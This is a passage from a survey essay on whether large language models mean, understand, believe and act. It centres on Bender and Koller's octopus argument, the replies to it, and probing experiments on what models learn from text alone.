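# Do large language models understand language and act as agents? Realist, eliminativist and intermediate positions

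## What is in dispute

Large language models are computer programs that produce text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are products that companies build around them. Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers disagree about how to describe what these programs do. They disagree even about a very short exchange, such as one in which a user types "What is the capital of Spain?" and the chatbot answers "Madrid".

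Most people would say that the chatbot understood the question, knew the answer and gave it. That description raises at least four separate questions. Do the words on the screen mean anything (does "Madrid" refer to the city, and is the answer true)? Did the chatbot understand what the user asked? Does it believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain? And did it answer on purpose, as a person does when trying to help?

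Familiar cases show that these questions can have different answers. A sentence in a phrasebook means something, though the phrasebook understands nothing. An actor who announces on stage that Madrid has fallen understands the line and speaks it on purpose, without believing it. People who talk in their sleep can produce a good sentence without any purpose. So a yes to the first question does not obviously imply a yes to the others, and Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, rely on that distinction. They ask whether the sentence on the screen has its ordinary meaning and expresses a truth, and they set aside, as harder, the question of whether Claude itself means anything by it. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from a nearly identical exchange, in which ChatGPT names Paris as the capital of France. They think that anyone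 who grants that the system answered the question will end up granting that it has beliefs and intentions too.

Three terms recur throughout the debate. Intentionality, in philosophy, means being about something. A thought of Madrid has intentionality, and so does a road sign that points there, even though the sign does nothing on purpose. A propositional attitude ("attitude" for short) is a mental state with a content that fits into a that-clause, such as believing that it will rain or hoping that it will. Folk psychology is the everyday practice of explaining and predicting behaviour by such attitudes. For example, Ana takes an umbrella because she believes that it will rain and wants to stay dry. People can give this explanation without looking inside Ana's head, and it is usually right. Much of the dispute is over whether explanations of this kind are true or only useful when people apply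 them to a chatbot.

None of the four questions is about consciousness, or whether it feels like anything to be a chatbot, and much of the debate can proceed without settling that. Cappelen and Dever give three reasons for leaving consciousness out of their book-length defence of AI minds. The subject is too hard, and its literature too large, to treat in passing. They doubt that the word picks out a single thing. And researchers on animal minds already study belief, reasoning and planning without first deciding which animals are conscious. The third reason is the strongest, because it shows that researchers already keep the questions separate in practice; the other two mostly explain why an author might choose a different subject. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the field, also separate agency from consciousness. They hold that even if systems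 built on language models have some limited agency, it does not follow that they are conscious. Consciousness is still relevant for anyone who thinks that one of the disputed notions requires it. For example, if wanting something is partly a matter of feeling pleasure at the prospect of getting it, then a system without feelings wants nothing. Moral status, or whether a system's interests count for anything, is a further question.

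### How the systems work

A language model operates on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, give the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer". One common method keeps "beautiful" whole and splits "Leiden" into "Lei" and "den". Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next:

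$$P(t_i \mid t_1, t_2, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Given "The capital of Spain is", a good model puts most of the probability on "Madrid". A separate procedure then picks a token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Repeating this process produces answers of any length. The model therefore supplies a distribution, and any particular answer is one sample from it. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, finds that people often confuse the distribution with the sample. The same question can get different answers even though the model hasn't changed, which makes it harder to infer the model's beliefs from its replies.

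A language model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives the token a position in a space with very many dimensions. Older systems gave each word one fixed position, so "bank" had the same numbers in a sentence about withdrawing money as in one about a swimmer by a river. Current models start with a generic embedding and revise it in layer after layer through a mechanism called "attention", which mixes in information from the tokens before it and gives the most weight to the most relevant ones. As a result, "bank" has a different position after "river" than after "money". To find out whether a model represents something, such as a grammatical fact or a fact about the world, researchers look for it in these revised embeddings.

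Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run it over a huge collection of websites, books, articles and code, often trillions of words. At each position they compare the model's probabilities with the token that in fact comes next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

$$-\log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the next word in the text is "Madrid". If the model gave "Madrid" a probability of one half, the penalty is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms); if it gave one in a hundred, the penalty is about 4.6. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, to reduce the penalty. Nobody labels the text, for instance by marking which words name cities. This stage produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow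 instructions. Given a question, it may well continue with another question.

Post-training turns the base model into a conversational system. Developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses, then use people's rankings of rival responses to steer it towards answers that the raters find helpful, honest and harmless. For mathematics and programming, they can train it more directly by using a program to mark each answer right or wrong and adjusting the weights to favour answers with better marks. Many recent models also learn at this stage to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Lin stresses that post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, rather than adding a removable filter to an unchanged model. This matters to the dispute because several sceptical arguments concern systems trained only to predict text, a description that fits base models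 but not ChatGPT or Claude.

People use "language model" for a base model, a chatbot and an agent, and an argument that holds for one may fail for another. Any model taken by itself, including a base model, is a function from a sequence of tokens to a set of probabilities for the next token. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that it does nothing until somebody embeds it in a larger system. A chatbot is one such system, in which one loop samples tokens until the reply is complete and another alternates turns between the user and the program.

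An agent adds what van Duijn and colleagues call a harness, the code around the model that assembles its prompts, runs tools for it and returns the results. If the model outputs a search query, for example, the harness runs the search, puts the findings into the next prompt and calls the model again. This cycle continues until the task is finished, with no person steering each step. Each call to the model is still a round of next-token prediction, but the whole system can search, write a program, run it and correct it. Shanahan notes that AI researchers use "agent" for anything one can view as perceiving its surroundings and acting on them, and that a text window counts as surroundings. This usage leaves open whether such a system acts in the sense that interests philosophers. Shanahan thinks talk of belief needs fewer caveats as one goes from the bare model to the chatbot, then to systems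 that take in images and use tools, and finally to robots.

Lin locates memory in these systems in three places. The weights hold the results of training and stay fixed once it ends. The context is the text the model is currently processing: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. External stores are files and databases that the surrounding software reads and writes. A chatbot that recalls a returning user's name gets it from an external store, since earlier conversations with the user did not change its weights.

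Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model understands and believes nothing because it only predicts tokens. The inference ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a full account of what the system does. Natural selection favoured whatever left more offspring, but it still produced eyes that see. This objection shows only that next-token prediction does not rule out understanding. Evidence that models do understand has to come from studying the trained models.

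Those models have changed a great deal since the debate began. When Bender and Koller published the best-known sceptical argument, *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU means "natural language understanding"), the leading examples were BERT and GPT-2, which nobody would now use as an assistant. In a survey from the first half of 2026, Millière and Buckner describe models that converse fluently on almost any topic and reliably pass short versions of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by typed conversation. The leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science, advanced mathematics and programming, and they solve competition problems that require a valid proof. Models had improved further by late 2026. Van Duijn and colleagues, writing in October, treat it as ordinary for a model to handle images as well as text, browse the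 web, run code it has written and work alongside other models.

Millière and Buckner also report that small changes to a puzzle can make performance collapse, but much of the evidence they cite comes from studies from 2023 and 2024. An argument that rests on an old model's mistakes is therefore weak. High scores are not conclusive either, because a system can get the right answers by exploiting accidental patterns in a test. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The remaining sceptical argument is that even excellent performance need not involve meaning, belief or purpose, and this is the form of scepticism worth examining.

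### Three positions

Answers to the four questions cluster into three positions. Eliminativists deny that language models have understanding, attitudes or agency. Many also answer no to the first question, and hold that any meaning in the reply "Madrid" comes from the person who reads it. Bender and Koller are usually cited on meaning. Millière and Buckner group them with the philosopher Titus, who explains the models' behaviour by their sensitivity to the statistics of language, not by what the words mean.

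Full realists answer yes to all four questions. Cappelen and Dever hold that ChatGPT is a linguistic and cognitive agent on a par with humans: it makes assertions and asks questions, it knows, believes and wants things, and it makes plans and carries them out. They accept that it cannot do everything a person can, and give hopping on one foot as an example.

Intermediate positions accept that language models produce meaningful language without attributing minds to them. Stone and Stojnić, who call meaning "a low bar", hold that the theory that fits human sentences already fits a chatbot's, without assuming that the chatbot has intentions or understands its user. Borg, as summarised by Millière and Buckner, also allows that a model's words have a meaning, inherited from the community that produced the training text, but denies that the model has the kind of intentionality that agency requires.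 Some versions of the position also allow the models something like speech acts, which are acts performed by saying something, such as asserting or promising.

| Position | What it grants | What it denies | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminativism | Fluent, useful text that readers can make sense of | Understanding, belief, desire and agency; often also that the words mean anything apart from a reader | Sceptics such as Titus; others also place Bender and Koller here |
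| Intermediate | Words with their ordinary meaning, reference and truth; on some versions, something like speech acts | That beliefs or intentions must lie behind the words | Stone and Stojnić; Borg |
| Full realism | Meaning, understanding, belief, desire, intention and action | That the models' unusual make-up or odd mistakes count against any of this | Cappelen and Dever |

The table simplifies the debate. A philosopher can apply a lenient standard to one notion and a strict standard to another. According to Millière and Buckner, for example, Butlin sets a standard for agency that many systems with tools and memory arguably meet, and a higher one for desire that most of them do not. Shanahan does not fit any row. He wrote in an earlier paper that a bare model "does not really know anything", and many readers took him for an eliminativist. He replies that he was asking when it is appropriate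 to use the word "belief", and that he does not wish to say what the systems really are.

"Eliminativism" here is a view about language models only. In the philosophy of mind, the word usually means the view that nobody, including humans, has beliefs and desires, because folk psychology is a false theory. Most eliminativists about language models are quite sure that humans believe and want things. It is others who apply the label to Bender and Koller. In their 2020 paper, they argue that a system trained only on form, the observable side of language, has no way to learn meaning. This commits them to denying that such a system has understanding, which they define as getting from an expression to what the speaker meant to convey by it. But they do not discuss belief or desire, and they exempt systems whose training data include more than form.

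## Bender and Koller's argument that meaning cannot be learned from form

Emily M. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, wrote their 2020 paper because other researchers had begun to say that models such as BERT "understand" text. Bender and Koller think this claim confuses form with meaning, and that more data and bigger models would not help. Their argument depends heavily on how they define these two terms.

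### The definitions and the argument

Form, the observable side of language, covers marks on a page, the bytes of a digital text, and the movements of the mouth or, in a signed language, of the hands and face. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, which are what speakers try to convey or bring about. M contains each pair (e, i) where people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding an expression means retrieving i given e.

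Most expressions belong to many such pairs. A guest who says "It's cold in here" may want someone to shut the window, or may be turning down an ice cream, or just making conversation. What stays constant across all these occasions is the conventional meaning, roughly that the temperature around the speaker is low. A language such as English provides a second relation, which pairs expressions with their conventional meanings:

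$$C \subseteq E \times S$$

Bender and Koller don't choose among theories of what a conventional meaning s is. They require only that it have an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true in some model of the world. So C, like M, connects language to things outside it.

A listener uses C to get to M. The host works out the conventional meaning s from the guest's words, then combines it with the situation and guesses about the guest's state of mind to arrive at the intent i. Bender (2026) gives an example in the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* in which this second step goes wrong. One person wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other says yes. The first takes this as advice to bring the umbrella, and the other objects that they never said so. The two agree on the conventional meaning of "yes" but disagree about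 what the speaker intended by it.

Bender and Koller do not number their premises, but the argument comes to this:

1. Meaning relates expressions to communicative intents, by way of conventional meanings. The intents, and whatever makes conventional meanings true or false, lie outside language.
2. To learn meaning, a system has to learn these relations.
3. A system can learn a relation only if its training data carry enough signal about both sides of it.
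4. A language model, in the sense of a system trained only to predict strings, gets nothing but form as training data.
5. Form alone does not carry enough signal about intents, or about what conventional meanings apply to.
6. Therefore a system trained only on form has a priori no way to learn meaning.

"A priori" means that the conclusion should follow from thinking about the set-up, before anyone runs an experiment. Premise 4 is true by stipulation. The argument depends mostly on premise 5, which Bender and Koller defend mainly with thought experiments.

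### The octopus test

A and B, two speakers of English, live alone on separate desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. Over time, it learns to predict how B will answer A, and it notices which words turn up in similar contexts. Then O, feeling lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller ask whether A will notice.

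A might not notice that O, the octopus, has replaced B as long as they stick to small talk. A and B have exchanged trivial news on many evenings, and O can produce new messages of the kind B used to send. Such talk is mainly social, so the messages only have to be coherent. Bender and Koller concede that O could succeed at this stage, which amounts to conceding that a system can chat well without understanding anything.

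Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed building instructions and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it cannot try out the design. It can only look back at B's replies to similar messages. "Rope" and "coconut" have occurred in the same contexts as "nail" and "mango", and B often answered messages about those with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that. A may be happy with this reply but, according to Bender and Koller, only because A alone gives it meaning. People who write English sentences usually have something to say, so A assumes this writer does too, supplies the conventional meaning of the words, and guesses at an intent that O never had.

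Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and begs O for a way to make a weapon. Stock praise would not help here. O would have to connect the words with actual sticks and bears and then think of a solution. Bender and Koller expect that A would see through the deception, if A survived. They gave A's plea to GPT-2 as a prompt. One reply recommended punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. Another recommended placing the sticks overhead, which would supposedly stop the heart and take away fear, and then holding them out to enter a "state of near perfect awareness".

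The bear stage tests more than meaning, since A needs reasoning and invention as well as a grasp of what "stick" refers to. Bender and Koller also use it to make a prediction, which they have stressed to different degrees. In *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020), an essay on the early debate, Julian Michael quotes from the online discussion at the conference where they presented the paper. Bender wrote that "the point isn't really whether O could fool A", and that the story is meant to show what is missing from the octopus's input. Koller wrote that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner that has only form. Michael concludes that the test is an illustration and was never a diagnostic tool. This fits Bender's remark better than the paper, where she and Koller predict that O's use of language will at some point diverge from that of a speaker who knows what the words are about.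 The prediction is very weak because it requires only that the system would fail some test, so passing many tests cannot refute it.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) drops the prediction that the humans will find the octopus out. In this stronger version they never do, but the octopus's messages still have no meaning of their own because it cannot assign them any. Progress in AI cannot refute this version, but only intuition supports its conclusion, as in John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions using a rule book. Bender and Koller's original version includes a prediction about behaviour, so it could, at least in spirit, turn out wrong.

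### Java, photographs and the dictionary

Bender and Koller also give two narrower examples that don't require creative thinking. In one, they take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs. Suppose developers train a language model of any size on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model gets only the text of the programs, without a compiler or any sample inputs or outputs. The developers then ask it to run a program and give the result.

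The other case uses English. The model trains on a large amount of text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. It then gets a photograph and a question about it. If the question is how many dogs in the picture are jumping, the correct answer is a number. If the question is what Kim was calling cute when she saw the picture and said "What a cute dog!", the correct answer is a region of the photograph.

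Bender and Koller agree that both tests are ridiculous and unfair. They say this is because the training data leave out what programs do and what English words refer to.

The Java argument has a gap, because code on GitHub includes unit tests, short checks in which programmers write down what a function should return. For example, a test might state that a function that doubles numbers should return 8 when given 4. Bender and Koller accept that a learner could get some of the meaning of Java from these tests, but they say its developers would first have to equip it to recognise and interpret them, which would add partial grounding to form. Michael replies that the learner needs no such equipment. When the next token in the text is the expected result, predicting it well means working out what the function returns, and training penalises the model for getting it wrong. Michael does see a risk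 that the learner will mistake programmers' habits in choosing test values for the rules of Java.

I think Michael is right about Java, but the reply doesn't apply as easily to English. A program's inputs and outputs are numbers and strings, which a programmer can type into the code, but the English word "dog" refers to an animal, which can't be part of a text. The photograph case is therefore closer to the real difficulty, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. This is the problem of how symbols connect to things if a system can explain each symbol only by more symbols. Harnad's example, which Bender and Koller adopt, is a person who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese, where every definition leads to further definitions.

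Linguistic form may carry more information about meaning than Bender and Koller's argument suggests. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) cites evidence that researchers can map word embeddings from language models onto image embeddings from vision models and retrieve the right visual concepts. If so, the relations among words resemble the relations among the things they name.

### What children need

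Bender and Koller cite research showing that children don't learn a language just by hearing it. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not pick up German. English-learning infants came to distinguish Mandarin speech sounds after brief sessions with a live speaker, but not after exposure to Mandarin television or radio. This is their reply to people who sometimes cite children as evidence that language models learn meaning.

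The important factor seems to be joint attention, in which child and caregiver attend to the same thing and both know it. Toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a label from somebody attending to the object with them, but not from a speaker behind a screen. Toddlers also had larger vocabularies when their caregivers tended to name whatever the child was already looking at.

This is a good answer to the claim about children, but it is poor evidence about machines. Television has pictures, so if the children's failure carried over to machines, it would count against training on text with images, which Bender and Koller regard as a promising way to learn meaning. The Mandarin study concerned speech sounds, which are part of a language's form. The infants failed to learn these from recordings, whereas language models learn the form of a language extremely well from text alone. Machines can therefore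 learn form without the conditions children need, and form is the only point on which the two can be compared directly.

### Does the conclusion follow?

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) treats Bender and Koller's thesis as true by definition, because if understanding means associating forms with intents, a system that deals only in forms does not understand. This reading makes the argument look more circular than it is. The definition establishes what a learner has to find out, but leaves open whether the learner can find it out from form, since people regularly learn about things that do not appear in their data.

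Suppose a shop's ledger records daily sales of umbrellas and sun cream but never mentions the weather. A statistician could discover that there are two kinds of day, each of which tends to come in runs, and could sort most of the days correctly, but would need only one labelled day to learn which kind is wet. Michael makes this point with hidden Markov models, which infer a sequence of unseen states from a sequence of observations, and warns that such a learner starts with a strong assumption about the structure behind the data.

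Having only form to learn from does not by itself mean that a learner has too little signal to learn meaning. Something may still be missing, but it matters how much. Michael imagines that O has worked out from the messages where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool, and saturated to washed out, without knowing what any of those words mean. O then swims to the surface and asks A to demonstrate the scales. After that it can use "lavender" correctly without ever having been shown anything lavender. Michael concludes that O learned the word partly under water and partly on land. Bender granted something close to this in the conference discussion. She said that a learner with a "toe hold" somewhere could in principle combine it with the patterns in language and get a long way. She did not say that such systems existed, or that getting a long way meant full understanding.

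Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, argues that O is in much the same position as a scientist. Astronomers watched lights move across the sky for centuries before they knew what moved them. Many theories fitted the observations, and a preference for simple theories helped them choose. O might likewise settle on the simplest account of a world above the sea that would explain the messages. O is somewhat worse placed than the astronomers, who could already see and handle objects and knew that the lights came from something, while O may not realise that the signals are about anything. This difference makes O's task harder but doesn't show that it is impossible, as Bender and Koller's argument requires.

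Guerzhoy also points to a failed prediction. GPT-2 completed "Three plus five equals" with wrong numbers or no number at all, and Bender and Koller wrote that such sums were beyond "any pure LM". Researchers have since trained small language models to add integers. Although this does not show that the models know what numbers are, it shows that Bender and Koller misjudged what a learner can extract from form, and premise 5 is the same kind of judgement.

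The a priori argument faces a dilemma because "learning meaning" can be taken in two ways. If it requires contact with things outside language, a system that has only dealt with text fails automatically, whatever it has worked out. Samuel Bowman, in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), finds the argument convincing on definitions of this kind, but notes that under them a translation program could use a rich model of the world to interpret each sentence and still operate without meaning, because it had built the model from text. Alternatively, learning meaning might require accurate information about how expressions relate to intents and things. It is this information that would affect what a system can do, but whether text carries enough of it is an empirical question, so the argument is no longer a priori.

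Philosophers disagree about whether meaning requires contact with the world. According to *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), the octopus thought experiment is most persuasive to someone who already assumes that only causal or informational links to the world can give an internal state its content. On a rival view, a state can represent something because their structures match, much as a map's layout matches a town's.

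Bender and Koller reply to complaints about their definition that they made it as general as they could. They say it had to link form to something other than language, because linking words to a deeper kind of syntax would leave out what language is for. That is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that a link to the world is required, not that the link has to be made through intents.

### Two relations and two replies

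Failing to learn M does not entail failing to learn C. Someone who takes every hint literally knows what "It's cold in here" conventionally means but doesn't realize that the speaker wants the window closed. Bender and Koller assert that form is too poor a source for either M or C. They don't claim that one failure follows from the other, so they need a separate reason for each. O's inability to form and test guesses about what A wants is a reason to think that it cannot learn M. The reason it cannot learn C has to be one that doesn't involve intents, namely that it doesn't know what "coconut" applies to.

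A system could also produce words that have conventional meanings without having learned C, the relation between expressions and those meanings. In Bender and Koller's example, A gives O's "Cool idea, great job!" its conventional meaning. The words have that meaning in English even though O doesn't know it. So even if the whole argument succeeds, someone could still hold that a chatbot's "Madrid" refers to Madrid.

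Bender and Koller consider the objection that enough text might cover practically every situation. They answer that the quantity of text is irrelevant, since O may listen for as long as it likes. People keep forming new intents about a changing world, and to keep up without learning meaning, O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of stimulus and response. This argument works against an octopus that uses a lookup table, but not against one that learns rules. A child who has learned to add can do infinitely many sums without having memorised them, and speakers can produce endlessly many sentences with a finite grammar. Bender and Koller need to show that no rule good enough to handle new situations can be learned from form, and the infinity of situations does not show this.

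Some researchers had trained translation systems on separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, they would seem to have learned meaning from form. Bender and Koller reply that we might instead conclude, perhaps surprisingly, that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That may be right, but a sceptic who says this after every success can never be proved wrong, and Michael warns against turning the unreliability of tests into a "grand excuse". Failures need the same caution. GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, so a bad continuation of a story about a bear is weak evidence about what it had or hadn't learned.

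### Chatbots with post-training, images and tools

Bender and Koller make a broad exemption for systems trained on more than form. It covers systems trained on reading-comprehension data, since such data mark how pieces of text relate in meaning, and a sufficiently sophisticated network might learn some aspects of meaning from them. Photographs paired with text could also help, as could dialogues that record whether the listener understood. Bender and Koller leave open the case of "tl;dr", which people put before a summary and which researchers used to make GPT-2 summarise. The model may find summaries without understanding the text, or the cue may count as a training signal that goes beyond form.

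By these standards, the argument does not apply to today's chatbots. Developers who train a model on images with captions provide the connection missing from the photograph case, and those who run the model's programs and reward the ones that work provide the results missing from the Java case. People who rank a chatbot's replies judge partly whether each reply did what the user wanted, so their rankings are evidence about intents. Tool use alone adds less, because an agent that runs code receives the output only as context for the current task unless developers also train the model on the outcome.

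In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) treats plain language models and chatbots trained on feedback separately when classifying the positions in this debate. Someone could accept Bender and Koller's conclusion about the plain models but reject it for the chatbots.

A sceptic can answer that the extra signals provide little grounding. Most of the training data is still text, and a ranking records that a rater preferred one reply to another, which isn't direct evidence of what anybody meant. Both points are fair, but they concern how much grounding is enough. If a system can learn a lot of meaning from a little grounding, these signals might be sufficient. The 2020 argument can't settle this because it was about systems with no such signals.

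### "Stochastic parrots" and the authors' later views

The phrase "stochastic parrot", which made this scepticism famous, comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In it, Bender, Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models could be too big, and mostly discussed their environmental and financial costs and the biases in their huge training sets. "Stochastic" means random or governed by probability. Lecture slides that Bender posted at the University of Washington define a stochastic parrot as a system that works by "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data, without taking account of what they mean. The octopus argument supports at most the part about meaning. It doesn't support "haphazardly", which describes how the models work inside and which nobody can establish by argument alone.

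Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, responded on Twitter with "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", as Tyson recalls in *LLM? More Like "Limited" Language Model*. Bender and Koller had already given a reason to reject this comparison between people and language models, which is that people learn words in the presence of other people and the things they talk about.

Bender has since applied the argument to chatbots, sometimes in stronger terms. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared the model to a Magic 8 ball, a toy that gives random answers. Taken literally, this is false, because models do better on easy questions than on hard ones and a Magic 8 ball does not. It would be more defensible to say that models are trained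 to predict text rather than to be truthful. Even that fits base models better than chatbots whose developers have rewarded correct answers.

On March 25, 2025, Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, lead author on a 2023 paper that reported "sparks" of general intelligence in language models. According to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025), Bender argued that the models train only on the form of words, that users supply the meaning they find in a chatbot's replies, and that anyone who claims more must provide extraordinary evidence and open access to the training data. Bubeck did not really contest the premises. He called understanding a continuum, said that it has to be probed in conversation because benchmarks cannot show it, and suggested asking whether a chatbot has helped its user to understand. The two were largely answering different questions. Both sides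 have reason to accept the demand for open data, since without knowing what a model was trained on, nobody can tell whether it has worked something out or recalled it.

Later that year Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*, a book against the industry's claims, and much of Bender's recent work is about the harm that such claims do. In her February 2026 lecture, she restates the octopus argument with GPT-3 as the example, but puts more weight on conversation as a joint activity, in which people work out together what they mean. She argues that readers do something similar with a text by an absent author, by forming an idea of the author's mind. This argument differs from the one about training data. If meaning requires a partner in that activity, then pictures and feedback would not be enough to give it to a chatbot. But Bender would then have to explain why a chatbot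 could not be such a partner, and the octopus argument doesn't explain that. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) conclude that, in practice, people should describe these systems by their functions and keep talk of agency for the people who use them.

Koller's group at Saarland University has since turned to studying how language models reason, plan and use tools. In the abstract of his 2026 talk *LLMs for language and reasoning*, Koller praises the quality of the text and code that models write and the "unprecedented amounts of knowledge" they seem to encode, but calls that knowledge faulty and inconsistent. He still holds that the way developers train them cannot, in principle, lead to "human-level language understanding". This is weaker than the claim in the 2020 abstract that a system trained on form cannot learn meaning at all,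 because a model could understand a good deal without reaching human level.

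## What models learn from text

Bender and Koller named several things that a system trained only on form should be unable to do. Researchers have since tested language models on versions of most of them, beginning with the plea for help against a bear.

### The bear

In December 2019 Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 the plea on its own, and it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" They then rewrote the plea as a conversation between a castaway and a survivalist, so that useful advice would be the natural continuation, and printed the first five results, which included advice to punch the bear. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to hug the bear and die. They concluded that GPT-2 had learned which activities tend to appear near the words "bear" and "stick", but not what the words mean.

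Current chatbots handle this prompt easily, usually telling A not to run, to back away while looking as large as possible, and to fight with the sticks only if the bear attacks. These answers don't refute the prediction, because chatbots have had more than form to learn from. Wilderness guides also give this advice, so a chatbot could be reusing it.

Memorisation alone does not explain well what language models do in general. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models can memorise only a limited amount and that they produce text found nowhere in their training data. This makes them unlike Blockhead, Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a table of all possible exchanges. But a model might still be blending familiar examples rather than grasping the situation, and it is hard to tell which from its replies alone. Experiments on small models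 are more informative, because researchers can control everything in the training text and then examine the model's internal workings.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers look for representations inside models. Engineers often use "representation" for any internal pattern that correlates with some feature of the input. Philosophers usually require more, and Millière and Buckner find broad agreement on two conditions. To represent a feature, an internal state must reliably carry information about it (the information condition). The system must also rely on that information, so that changing the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the state is supposed to represent (the use condition).

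A model continuing "The keys to the cabinet" should predict "are", because the subject is "keys", but a model that went by the nearest noun would predict "is". To check the information condition for the claim that a model represents whether the subject is singular or plural, researchers record the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its prediction) for many sentences and label each sentence "singular" or "plural". They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe also labels new sentences correctly, the activations contain the information.

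A model's activations might contain information about grammatical number that the model doesn't use, so testing the use condition requires an intervention. Researchers remove that information from the activations, changing as little else as they can, and check whether the model's verbs still agree with their subjects. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, agreement got worse.

A representation can also be wrong, and these two tests don't account for that. A frog has a neural state that flies trigger, and now and then a bee triggers it too. If the state stands for whatever triggers it, it stands for "fly or bee" and is never wrong. The usual remedy is to say that the state stands for what it has the function of tracking. Frogs have the state because it helped their ancestors catch flies, so its function is to track flies, and it is wrong when a bee triggers it. Training might give a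 model's internal states functions in a similar way.

With a theory of what the state is for, researchers can examine individual errors. Suppose the subject is singular but the model produces a plural verb. If the probe reads "plural", and pushing the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject as plural. Pretraining plausibly explains why such a state exists, since a model that loses track of the subject predicts verbs badly. But grammatical number is a fact about language, and it is more controversial whether a model trained on text can represent anything else.

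### Programs

Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, ran the experiment closest to the Java case. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid with obstacles and markers. Their version had an eight-by-eight grid and five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. They generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten commands and ran each on five random grids. For each program, the training text gave the five starting grids, the five final grids and then the program itself. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on this text only to predict the next token.

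The training text showed where the robot started and where it ended up, but never the states in between. Suppose the robot faces east and the program is "move, turnRight, move". After the first command the robot is one square further east, after the second it faces south, and after the third it is also one square further south. Jin and Rinard asked whether the model kept track of the robot as it wrote a program. They gave the model 10,000 new sets of starting and final grids, and after each command they used probes to look for the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle.

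By the end of training, 92.4% of the model's programs turned every starting grid into the right final grid. In the first half of training, its programs were repetitive and about 10% were correct. In the next quarter they became much more varied, but the share that were correct only reached 25%. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter, when variety hardly changed. Over the second half, the probes' accuracy closely tracked the rising share of correct programs. Averaged over the three features, final accuracy was 63% for the simplest probe and 82% for the most powerful.

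The probe might instead have learned to run the program itself, using activations that contain only a list of the commands so far. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the commands mean. Under one set of alternative rules, "turnRight" turns the robot left and "turnLeft" turns it right. They worked out where the robot would have gone under the new rules and trained new probes to read this from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the new probes should have done as well as the old ones, but they did worse. For the middle-sized probe, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.7% when left and right were swapped, and to 66.7% when nearly every command took on an unrelated meaning.

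So the activations seem to favour the real rules, but it is hard to say by how much. A probe can easily compute a mirrored path from the true one, which would keep the first drop small. However, the training text includes the final grids, which fit the real rules but not the altered ones, and this may have made the original probes more accurate.

This counts against Bender and Koller's reply about unit tests, since Jin and Rinard did nothing to equip the model to interpret its examples. But the experiment differs from the Java case, which allows no examples, and its programs have no loops or conditions. It also bears mainly on the information condition, because Jin and Rinard changed the rules of the language but not the model's activations. The probes improved along with the programs, which suggests but does not establish that the model uses the information.

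### What text can reveal in principle

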